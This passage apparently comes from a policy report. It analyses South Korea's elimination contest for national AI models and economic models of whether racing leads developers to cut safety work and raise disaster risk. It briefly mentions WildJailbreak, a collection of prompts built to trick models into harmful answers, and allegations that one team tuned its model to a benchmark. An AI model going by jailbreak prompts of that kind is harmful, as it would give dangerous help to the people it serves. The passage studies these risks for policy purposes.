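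Evidence from real contests is also mixed. In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti examined 755 software contests to which the organiser randomly assigned entrants. Most entrants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. According to *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, a larger field can raise or lower effort, depending on how common very good luck is.

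This research all treats more effort, or a better winning entry, as the goal. If safety earns no points, the number of survivors that produces the most effort on scored work may also lead teams to neglect safety the most. Suppose five teams are equally good and luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points. One more point then raises a team's chance of surviving by 5.5 percentage points if the government keeps two teams, but by only 3.9 if it keeps four. Dropping one team at a time therefore gives teams a weaker incentive to score points at each cut, but there are more cuts.

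### The case for elimination

Elimination saves money by ending weak projects early. In the invented contest, the government pays 160 to four teams after round one and 120 to three teams after round two. Keeping all five teams for both stages would cost 400 instead of 280. The saving disappears if the government passes the losers' resources to the remaining teams, as it does in Korea.

Rosen compared elimination with a round robin, in which every contestant meets every other. Elimination costs less because the organizer stops testing probable losers, but it provides less precise information. One failed training run may eliminate a good AI team, and the government would never learn what the team could have done in a later round.

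Elimination could also make teams more careful if the judges scored safety as accurately as capability. Under a grant with no safety conditions, a developer whose customers do not reward safety at all would spend none of its 100 units on it. If safety earned 4 points per √s in the first round of the invented contest, the same rate as capability, the developer would spend about 44. The high value of surviving, which leads developers to move compute away from unscored safety work, would then give them a reason to spend compute on safety too.

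Repeated rounds could also remove careless teams if the score favors careful ones, because they magnify whatever tendency the score already has. Rosen gives a formula for how the share of strong players changes when players are paired at random. Suppose half the teams are careful and a careful team beats a careless one two times in three. After three rounds, 74% of the remaining teams are careful. If careless teams win two times in three instead, because they put more compute into capability, only 26% of the remaining teams are careful.

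## Who bears the harm, and does it matter which teams the state subsidises?

A team that cuts safety work keeps what it gains in the ranking, while most of the harm from a less safe model falls on other people, which economists call an externality. Users may lose their data, the public may suffer a cyberattack, and rival developers may lose customers if an accident makes people distrust AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

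Suppose, in the units of the earlier examples, that a security test costs a team 4 and makes a serious data leak 5 percentage points less likely. A leak would cost the team 100 in lost business and cost other people 300. On average the test saves 20, of which 5 goes to the team. A team with a secure grant runs the test because 5 is more than the test costs. In the contest from those examples, the engineers could instead add one point to the team's score, which is worth 2. Giving up that point raises the cost of the test to 6, which is more than the team would save, so the team skips it.

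The country gains nothing from that 2, because raising one team's chance of surviving lowers another's. The team therefore ignores two effects on others, the harm to the public and the loss to its rivals, and only the second comes from the contest. If the team had to pay for all the damage from the leak, it would run the test even in the contest.

### The model behind the race argument

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known application of this argument to AI. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

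A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n equal teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. Against this, the team adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

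s = μ/(e × n),

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) states that when teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. This knowledge can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, μ = 3 and e = 1, both take full precautions when they have no information about capabilities, but the probability of disaster is 30% when they can compare them. An organiser that publishes scores after each round gives teams some of this knowledge.

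Bova and colleagues used the model to study a promise by all developers to give away part of any enormous profits. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the winner's safety doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 if it gives half the prize to causes that every team values as highly as its own profits. A government could try something similar by reserving part of the later funding for dropped teams, which would narrow the gap between surviving and losing.

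### Cheaper compute for every team, or for one

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, added the price of compute to a race of this kind. Each team buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the probability that a team avoids causing a disaster. θ measures how much harder an AI model becomes to make safe as it gets stronger. A team's chance of winning is its share of the teams' total performance, and every team loses d if a disaster occurs. Jensen and colleagues solved the mathematical model by computer and checked their claims at many combinations of inputs, but did not prove them.

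When the teams are identical, cheaper compute for everyone reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β and increases it if θ is smaller. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and a team doubles its compute for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29% when θ is 2 and rise by 19% when θ is 0.5.

Equal grants of processors should have a similar effect on teams that could not otherwise buy enough compute, so whether the grants make models safer would depend on θ, α and β. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers know far less about how compute improves safety than about how it improves performance.

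If the state gives compute to only one team, a moderate subsidy can reduce safety, because the favoured team spends much of it on performance. But as the subsidy grows, the rivals eventually cannot compete, and the favoured team can focus on safety. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy brings the probability of disaster as close to zero as the government likes.

That result holds only if the prize is fixed in size. If the team also gains from better performance after its rivals have fallen behind, it has a reason to keep spending on performance. A national champion probably does gain from it, because it still has to compete with foreign models and its government wants it to be strong.

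Most governments can afford only a moderate subsidy, and then the choice of team matters. Jensen and colleagues compared giving it to one team with giving the same subsidy to its rival:

| Team that receives the subsidy | If any team can cause a disaster | If only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| The team better at turning compute into performance | Safer if θ is high, less safe if θ is low | Safer if θ is above −1 |
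| The team that believes safety is harder to achieve | No general rule | Safer if the two teams' beliefs differ enough |
| The team that expects to lose more in a disaster | Less safe if θ is low, otherwise mixed | Mostly the same, with some exceptions |

Subsidising a slightly more careful team can make a disaster more likely. Its less careful rival cuts safety to keep up, and the more careful team may not add enough safety to compensate. If the less careful team gets the subsidy instead, it gains a lead and feels less pressure to cut safety, while the more careful team is unwilling to give up much safety to catch it. When θ is high, subsidising neither team can be safer than subsidising either one.

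South Korea moves the losers' resources to the surviving teams. As long as two or more similar teams remain, each has more compute but faces an equally well-equipped rival, so the result for identical teams applies. No team gains the overwhelming advantage that makes a single large subsidy safe. The government could make one team unbeatable early on, but it would then lose the comparison it set up the contest to make.

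### How much of the haste comes from the contest?

In Gan's model of three racing labs, a common rule would lengthen development from 18 months to 69. The model also separates the effect of the contest from the effect of the externality. The externality arises because a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

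Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. (A cumulative hazard of 0.12 corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of about 11%.) Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.0025, which is the monthly discount rate. For a racing lab it is 0.083, because the externality adds 0.005 and the contest adds 0.075.

The probability of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 6% under the common rule. The share of this gap that the contest explains depends on which force Gan removes first:

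| Share of the gap explained by the contest | Race with a 75% risk | Race with a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed after the externality | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because each force strengthens the other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning, three times as much weight relative to the danger. Removing either force therefore slows the labs substantially. At the lower level of risk, the externality explains more than half of the gap on average, so ending the contest would leave much of the problem unsolved.

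These percentages concern speed, and Gan holds fixed the share of compute that labs spend on safety. The model's inputs are hypothetical, not measured. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of companies come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed many of the other inputs. Even the common rule maximises only the labs' joint payoff and leaves out harm to the public.

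In one variation, Gan required every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%. The labs responded by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk fell only to 54%. The risk was 4% under the common rule with the same safety spending.

Gan also finds that both forces disappear if every lab publishes its capability findings at once, because nobody can get ahead. Korea's publication requirement partly achieves this, but the judges still rank each team on its own model. A team that publishes only when it submits that model keeps its advantage for the round.

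### When rivals can slow down together

Developers who share a danger may also restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two companies that can change speed at any time. They assumed that safety knowledge improves at a steady rate and that a disaster becomes possible only when the leading company's capability gets ahead of that knowledge.

Whether the companies race or slow down depends on the rate of disaster they would face if they raced. Below a first threshold, they cannot sustain a joint safe pace. Between the first threshold and a second, they may either race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above the second, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a company gains by slowing down even if its rival does not. Companies may therefore race hardest when each thinks a disaster is unlikely.

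Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. In their model, companies can respond to each other's moves, and fear of that response keeps them slow. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information about rivals reduces safety, because their teams choose safety only once and use the information to decide how much of it to give up. Contestants in an elimination tournament can respond between rounds, but a pact to go slowly would be hard to keep because one of them has to be eliminated at the next cut.

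### Is a field of two safer than a field of five?

An elimination tournament reduces the number of teams and may increase what each survivor receives. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled both changes for companies racing to build artificial general intelligence. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they spend a larger share of it on speed, and existential risk rises. The effect of giving each company more resources depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

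This gives little support for elimination, because the relevant count includes every company in the race. Cutting Korea's field from five teams to two would hardly change it.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that risk can be highest with two competitors. In that model, the least restrained player determines the risk for everyone, and the only drawback of restraint is a weaker position in the contest. A small loosening of restraint is less likely to change who wins when there are many players. The benefit of loosening is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five.

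With more players, each also has less to lose in a catastrophe, because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize. With both effects included, Polborn's formula implies that going from five players to two increases the pressure if winning is worth less than three times the harm a catastrophe would do to a player, and reduces it if winning is worth more. In Gan's scenario, the risk is 53% with two labs and 75% with three. The theory therefore gives no general reason to think the last rounds of a contest are safer than the first.

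### Teams behind the frontier

Most of these models describe companies that might build the world's most powerful AI, but state-funded contests mainly support teams trying to catch up. This changes both the likely harm and who suffers it.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, likewise assume that danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, and that only the leader's level matters. Under these assumptions, a team well behind the frontier adds no danger of its own, however careless it is. The models are therefore poor evidence that a national contest makes a global catastrophe more likely, unless its teams catch up or push the leaders to go faster.

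The more likely harms from such teams are misuse of their models, insecure deployment and the release of open weights after too little testing. Any team can cause these harms, including one that finishes last, so the version of Jensen and colleagues' model in which every team carries its own risk fits better. If each of five teams has an independent 2% chance of causing a serious incident, the chance of at least one incident is about 10%. If the contest doubles each team's risk to 4%, that chance rises to about 18%.

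Dropping a team doesn't remove its share of this risk. Anyone who has downloaded its model's weights can keep using them, and companies may already have built the model into their products. The team also has less money to find and fix faults.

These harms also give the contestants less reason for restraint than a catastrophe would. In the race models, a disaster ruins every developer, so each has some interest in avoiding it. A leak of one team's user data may not harm its rivals and may even bring them customers. For a young company, losing its place in the programme could be worse than an incident with its model. Its enmity, in Armstrong and colleagues' terms, would then be above 1, a case they left out.

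How much a weaker model adds to misuse depends on which models are already available. A criminal who can download a stronger open model gains little from a Korean one, except perhaps for fraud in Korean, if the national model writes the language better. But insecure deployment, such as a badly protected government chatbot, can expose citizens' records whether or not better models exist elsewhere.

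For these harms, the timing of deployment matters more than the pace of research. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that companies deploy too early when the first to enter gains an advantage, and that this is more likely when their systems are technologically similar. Teams that train on the same state-supplied data may well build similar systems. Companies may also wait too long, to learn from their rivals' experience. A common evaluation date removes that option, because every team must submit its model before it can learn from the others' mistakes.

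A government that runs a contest can bind all its contestants to a common safety rule, which no single lab can do. When one lab in Gan's scenario slows down alone, it achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring, because its rivals keep racing. Such a rule would do little about a race among foreign companies, but it could prevent much of the harm from models that the contestants deploy at home. The government may still hesitate to impose one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that countries face their own trade-off between advancing domestic AI and adopting safety measures that could slow it, particularly if they think other countries are not adopting such measures.

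## What has South Korea's national AI contest rewarded?

Safety has counted for very little in South Korea's contest. In the second round, it was one subject in a benchmark worth 15 points out of 100, and the four teams would have finished in the same order without that benchmark. Users' ratings had much more influence on which team was eliminated. The government also enforced one condition that teams could not offset with points, but it concerned independence from foreign technology.

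### From five teams to three

The government announced the project in June 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. Koreans shorten its name to dokpamo (독파모). The original goal was to reach about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, as Lee Gyu-lee (2026) recalled in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. This goal covers only capability, and it rises whenever the leading models improve, so a team that has met it can later fall short even if its own model hasn't gotten worse.

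The Ministry of Science and ICT chose five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and NC AI. The consortia presented their first models in Seoul on 30 December 2025, The Korea Times (2025) reported. The ministry planned to drop one team in the first round and choose two winners by the end of 2026, according to Digital Today and AJP's *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model* (2026).

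The ministry departed from this plan at the first cut. On 15 January 2026 it dropped two teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI, and then opened a place for a new one. Motif Technologies, a start-up, won that place but was eliminated on 18 August, when LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced to the last stage. At that point the ministry expected to name two winners early in 2027 (Park, 2026, *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*). By October it had settled on February for the announcement, and the third evaluation was under way.

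The surviving teams receive more computing power at each stage. Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reported support of about 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors in the second half of 2026, up from around 768 in the first half. A ministry official said renting the processors for six months would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, or 120 billion won for all three, according to Ahn (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

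Passing the second round was therefore worth at least 40 billion won to a team. It also gave the team a chance of a final place, two in three if the remaining teams are equally strong. If a final place were worth another 40 billion won, the survival value in the second round would have been about 67 billion. The actual value of a final place is uncertain because the government is reconsidering what the winners will get, now that it plans a separate programme for frontier models from 2027.

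### How the ministry divided the points

In both rounds, benchmarks were worth 40 points, expert reviews 35 and user ratings 25. The contents of each part changed:

| Part of the score | Round one (January 2026) | Round two (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, 40 points | National benchmark, 10; 13 international tests, 20; five tests against the foreign model each team aims to match, 10 | Artificial Analysis index, 25; national benchmark, 15 |
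| Experts, 35 points | Ten outside experts | Ten outside experts |
| Users, 25 points | 49 professional users | 49 professional users, 15; 185 members of the public, 10 |

The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body, ran the national benchmark. Digital Today reported that in round one the NIA tested mathematics, knowledge and long-text comprehension, and assessed reliability and safety with the country's AI Safety Institute. In round two the NIA added Korean and instruction following, for a total of seven subjects, according to Seo (2026) in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*. Kim Hyun-ah (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, counted eight, with "social safety" as a separate subject.

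The Artificial Analysis index comes from a private company in San Francisco and combines nine tests. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두* (Seo, 2026) lists the tests, which cover office tasks, banking tools, coding, science and long documents, among other things. One measures how often a model invents facts, but none is a dedicated safety test.

The experts in round two gave up to 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for the expected effect on Korean industry and the wider AI ecosystem. The ministry removed the highest and lowest marks for each team and averaged the rest. The users tried the models on websites the teams had built and rated each model from 1 to 5.

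### What the safety points were worth

The subjects in the national benchmark probably did not count exactly equally. In round two, SK Telecom received 13.4 points for the benchmark and Upstage 13.3, even though Upstage's marks in the separate subjects added up to 732.4 and SK Telecom's to 728.7.

Under this assumption, safety was worth roughly 2 points in 100 in round one, when the benchmark had five subjects, and 2.1 in round two, when it had seven. The ministry had raised the benchmark's total points by half, but the new subjects took up almost all of the increase. If "social safety" was an eighth subject with the same weight, the two safety subjects together were worth 3.75 points.

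The teams also had few of these points left to win. They averaged 13.05 out of 15 on the national benchmark, or 87%, and the best team had 13.4. If their safety marks were about as high as their other marks, a team with perfect safety answers would have gained only about 0.3 points. The teams averaged 9.48 out of 25 on the Artificial Analysis index, or 38%, so they had much more to gain from improving capability.

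Each additional percentage point on the index added 0.25 to a team's total, while each additional percentage point on safety added about 0.02, roughly a twelfth as much. LG AI Research could have gained a full point by raising its index score from 31 to 35, the level SK Telecom reached. It would have needed 47 more percentage points on safety to gain as much. In the invented example with 100 units of compute, rewarding safety at a twelfth of the rate for capability would raise a team's safety compute only from 10 units to 13.

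User ratings could even have cancelled out the points a team earned for safety. Suppose a team makes its model refuse more requests, and mistaken refusals annoy users enough to lower its average rating by 0.1 on the five-point scale. The team would lose 0.3 points from the professional users and 0.2 from the public, and would have to raise its safety mark by 23 percentage points to make up the loss.

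The experts may also have given some credit for care. The ministry said LG's model had done well on reliability and risk management, and LG had the highest expert score, though by only 0.2 points. But the experts had no points set aside for safety, so it is impossible to tell how much of LG's score came from risk management and how much from its research record or business plans.

### Why the team with the best benchmark score went out

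The ministry published all four teams' scores on 27 August 2026, and Kim Hyun-ah reported them in full:

| Team | Index (25) | National benchmark (15) | Experts (35) | Professional users (15) | Public (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
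| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG, the last team to survive. It scored 4.1 points higher than LG on the index, but 2.4 lower with the experts, 2.9 lower with the professional users, 1.9 lower with the public and 0.1 lower on the national benchmark.

Without the national benchmark, SK Telecom would have had 57.2 points, Upstage 56.6, LG 56.2 and Motif 53.1, so the ranking would have been the same. If Motif had earned full marks in every subject on the benchmark, including safety, it would have had 68.1 points and still finished last. Both results hold however the ministry weighted the subjects.

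Without the ratings from both groups of users, Motif would have been second and LG would have been eliminated. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice-minister, said that the public's ratings had not affected who was eliminated, and he was right, since Motif still comes last if only the public's 10 points are removed. It also comes last if only the professional users' 15 points are removed, though by just 0.3 points.

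The strongest model on the main capability index lost, which does not fit a contest that scores capability alone. The ministry had decided to reward usefulness too. After round one, in response to calls for a closer look at independence and practical use, it raised the related marks in the expert review from 10 to 15. Ryu said that Motif had shown outstanding technology but was somewhat weaker in usability. Another senior official told Edaily that Motif's scores were generally low for expertise as well.

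A team that responds to these rules would move some engineers from benchmark problems to the product. Some of that product work makes a model safer. Lee Seung-hyun (2026), an adjunct professor at Gachon University, argued in *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* that users notice how often a model invents facts, whether it follows instructions through a long task and how it recovers from failure. They would not notice whether the developer had protected the model weights or tested for dangerous capabilities, so the user ratings gave teams no reason to do more of either.

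### The independence gate

The Korean contest has a gate, a minimum standard that a team must meet whatever its total score. In January, the ministry used it to eliminate Naver Cloud, judging that the company's model was not independent. Naver Cloud had scored among the top four teams, with LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, and only NC AI had scored below the cut-off.

Digital Today described three sides to this judgement. On the technical side, teams may use open-source designs, but they must reset the weights and train the model themselves. On the policy side, Korea must be able to develop and run the model in any situation without outside control or restrictive licences. The ministry linked this requirement to the risk of leaked state secrets and threats to national security. On the ethical side, teams must respect licences and disclose what they have borrowed.

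The gate has some connection to safety, because it protects the country from a national-security harm, losing control of its model to a foreign supplier. But it does not cover what users could do with the model, so a wholly Korean model that gave detailed help with a cyberattack would pass.

The independence requirement affected teams' incentives very differently from the points, because Naver Cloud would have lost its place even with perfect scores in every other respect. After that, no team could expect a better benchmark result to make up for a lack of independence. In round two, the experts again checked for a minimum standard of independence, and all four teams were ranked on points. The published criteria contain no such minimum for safety.

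The ministry then tried to add a fourth team. It invited the two teams it had just dropped, the groups that had failed to make the first five, and any other capable company. Naver Cloud, NC AI and the internet company Kakao all said they were not considering it, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). People in the industry said companies were reluctant because the three surviving teams had a head start, the work would tie up engineers, a second defeat would hurt, and a company that had already made other plans had little to gain.

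Their refusal suggests that a place is worth more to some companies than to others. For a large company with its own processors, the government's support may not be worth the expense and embarrassment, although models of elimination tournaments usually assume that everyone wants to stay in. A small company depends more on that support. The Financial News quoted one industry official who said that chances to use high-performance processors with government support were extremely rare in Korea. Motif, which had not made the first five, took the chance.

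### Motif's objection

Motif first accepted its elimination, then filed an objection nine days later (Yoo, 2026, *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*). The company said it wanted to know how it could have the best score on the index but the lowest total, and that it did not want to overturn the result or take part in round three.

One of Motif's complaints was that its 16-point lead over LG on the index, 47 to 31, shrank to about 4 points in the government's score, Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The ministry had only divided each team's index score by four to fit a 100-point scale into 25 points, so Motif's objection was really to the weight of the index.

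Motif's complaint about the users was harder to answer. It asked whether they had known which company made each model. SK Telecom and LG are household names in Korea, and a start-up can reasonably worry that people will rate familiar brands more generously. If both groups had rated Motif about 0.65 points higher on the five-point scale, it would have overtaken LG. But Upstage is also a start-up, and its ratings were close to those of the two large companies, so brand recognition can hardly explain the whole gap.

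Motif also wanted to know what the experts had based their marks on, and even some of its critics agreed that this was unclear. An employee of a rival company complained that outsiders could not tell how the ministry had chosen the experts or what standards they had used, according to Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) in *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"*. Lee Seung-hyun, who mostly defended the evaluation, thought that ten people were too few to decide 35 points and that nobody could reproduce their judgement.

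The ministry released the scores in stages. It named only the three survivors on 18 August, published the winner of each part and the averages two days later, and released the complete table on 27 August after Motif asked for it and the other teams agreed. The ministry said it had been cautious because naming the leaders after round one had raised their profile more than their scores justified and risked stigmatising the other teams, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models*.

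On 10 September the agency handling Motif's objection dismissed it. Motif had attached a six-page statement, but the reply gave only the result, according to Edaily's *6장 입장문 냈는데…독파모 이의제기에 돌아온 정부 답변은 '기각' 한줄* (2026). *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reported that the ministry said it would explain the reasons to the company separately. The three remaining teams therefore missed a chance to learn how experts weigh a strong model against a weak product, or whether they give any credit for safety.

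### Did Motif train for the test?

Before the result came out, people in the industry were asking whether Motif had tuned its model to the index, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". An American data company, AfterQuery, had announced on LinkedIn that it was the only data partner for Motif's model. AfterQuery finds a model's weak areas and supplies data and training methods to improve them. Motif answered that the two companies had worked to improve the model's ability to carry out tasks, not only its benchmark scores.

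The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company found no evidence that the model had systematically memorised the tests or that Motif had fitted it too closely to them, Ahn reported. Based on this finding and its expert review, the ministry concluded that the competition had been fair and left the scores unchanged.

Rivals were not satisfied, and one suggested that Motif publish its scores from before and after its work with AfterQuery. Motif's first place on the index and last place everywhere else would be expected if its model had been tuned to the index. The same results would be expected if a small research company had built a strong model but had little experience of turning it into a service. The published scores cannot show which explanation is right. Ryu described Motif in terms similar to the second, as a company with a small research staff and a focus on research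 and development.

Lee Seung-hyun thought the incentive mattered more than Motif's intentions. He wrote that Motif had bought a dataset related to the index, that it denied training specially to raise its score, and that nobody had established any cheating. But once an outside index carries points, every team has a reason to train for it. Artificial Analysis tries to stay ahead of developers by regularly changing its tests and their weights, whereas the ministry had announced in advance that the index would be worth a fixed 25 points.

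The dispute was about capability scores and does not show that Motif's model was dangerous. A team could train for the safety questions in the same way, but it would have had little reason to, because only about 2 points were at stake.

### The teams' part in writing the rules

The contestants helped to set the criteria the ministry used to judge them. Before round one, officials and the five teams met several times to settle the method. The ministry did the same with the four teams before round two, sent them the final version and received no objections, according to *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (Choi Hyo-kyung, Ahn and Seo, 2026). Motif's rivals argued in August that a company that had attended these meetings could hardly say the criteria surprised it.

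The ministry calls its approach a "moving target". It adjusts the goals every six months because the technology changes so quickly, and discusses the new criteria with the teams each time. These changes affect the ranking considerably. LG had the highest benchmark score in round one, 33.6 out of 40. In round two, after the Artificial Analysis index replaced most of the earlier tests, LG had the lowest score of the four teams, 20.6.

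Changing the tests makes it harder to train for them. It also makes slow investments less attractive, since a year of work may earn a team no points in the next round. This would discourage safety projects that take longer than one round, even if the ministry started to reward them.

Consultation could in principle help with safety, because the meetings let the teams ask for a common rule against cutting safety work. It is not publicly known whether any team did. Each team also had a reason to argue for criteria that suited its own model, and the people who might suffer from an unsafe model were not among the contestants.

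### "Not a simple ranking competition"

When critics demanded the scores, the ministry replied that the project was meant to help Korean AI companies grow and to improve the AI ecosystem, and was "not intended as a simple ranking competition or to eliminate teams".

This may well be what officials want, and they hesitated to publish rankings that could hurt a company. But in both rounds the ministry ranked the teams on total points and dropped the lowest, so whatever its purpose, a team has to consider the risk of elimination when deciding how to use its engineers.

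Ryu said in August that Motif could apply to other government programmes, but that special measures to support one company would not be appropriate. Ahn Kwang-seob, an adjunct professor at Sejong University, said that what happened to the dropped team over the next six months would prove the claim to be building an ecosystem, according to *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (Seo, 2026).

On 27 August the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the government needed to consider whether an evaluation and competition system from a year and a half earlier was still valid when AI trends changed every three to six months. He was concerned with how to produce world-class models, not with whether the contest made teams careless.

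The experts Seo asked about round three had similar priorities. They wanted more varied benchmarks, clear usability targets, and measurements such as response time and running cost instead of general impressions. One suggested recording exactly which version of a model the users had tried, so that others could repeat the evaluation. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University came closest to raising safety, saying that a national model had to suit Korea's factories, language, culture and security needs.

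## How much safety work did the Korean teams show?

Upstage and LG AI Research trained their models to handle harmful requests safely, and LG reported high scores on its own safety test. Neither company listed a benchmark that measures how much its model could help with a serious attack, and the government's safety institute has kept most of its results private.

The teams may have done more safety work than they published. Companies write technical reports partly to advertise their models, and a company that has tested whether its model helps with cyberattacks may prefer not to describe what it found. If a report doesn't mention a test, that is only weak evidence that the team never ran it.

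### Safety in training

Upstage gave a detailed account of its safety work in round one. Its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) sorts risks into 38 categories, including child safety, weapons and critical infrastructure, and sets a type of response for each. The model should refuse requests for help with a bomb or a fraud and explain the danger. If someone asks about suicide, the model should offer support and crisis lines without giving instructions, because a bare refusal could do harm.

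Upstage also trained the model on harmless questions that look dangerous, such as questions about historical atrocities, so that it would refuse fewer of them by mistake. This could also protect the team's user ratings in the contest.

Upstage and LG both addressed safety late in training. Upstage first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to improve reasoning on about 200,000 prompts. A second phase covered safety, writing quality and users' preferences. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar order. The last training stage covered safety, chat, tool use and creative writing, and LG tried to preserve the model's reasoning ability during this stage.

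The last stage is the easiest to shorten when a team is running out of time, though neither company has reported doing so. The schedules were tight. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom built A.X K1 in about four months and planned about 75 days of that for the main training run. If the stages did not overlap, this left about six weeks for everything else.

Upstage wrote less about safety in round two. The company trained twelve specialist models, one of them for safety, and then trained a single model to imitate all twelve. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes at length how the company taught the model to write software and do office work, but not how it trained the safety specialist.

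This change matches the contest's new scoring. In round two, 25 points depended on the Artificial Analysis index, which includes office and banking tasks. Ahn Kwang-seob of Sejong University read all four teams' technical reports for *독파모 2차평가 눈앞...무엇을 '평가' 해야 하나* (2026) and named six of the tests in the index, and Upstage reported results on four of those six. But developers everywhere were moving towards AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, so Upstage might have made the same change without the contest.

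### Safety scores

LG tested K-EXAONE on two safety benchmarks. One was WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts that try to trick models into giving harmful answers. The other was KGC-Safety, which LG developed itself and which includes risks specific to Korea. Wizwand's *Safety Evaluation on KGC-SAFETY (test)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, gives these scores out of 100:

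| Model | Universal values | Social safety | Korean sensitivity | Future risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE (LG) | 97.5 | 96.9 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 96.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 94.6 | 96.9 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.0 | 77.5 | 71.0 | 62.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.5 | 54.7 | 66.2 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (LG's earlier model) | 63.6 | 57.2 | 60.7 | 46.7 | 58.0 |

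Digital Today reported that LG announced an average of 97.83 across the four parts, but the four scores in the table average 95.9. The two figures may come from different versions of the test or the model.

LG's lead is largest on Korean sensitivity, as expected from a Korean company that wrote the questions. LG may also have used the same list of risks to train the model and write the test. If so, the score shows that the training worked on the risks it listed, but is weaker evidence about attacks LG did not think of.

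LG AI Research announced that its round-two model, K-EXAONE 2.0, averaged 94.6 across KGC-Safety and a second test, ROK-Fortress, which covers geopolitically sensitive subjects. This is slightly below the first model's score, but the second test may be harder.

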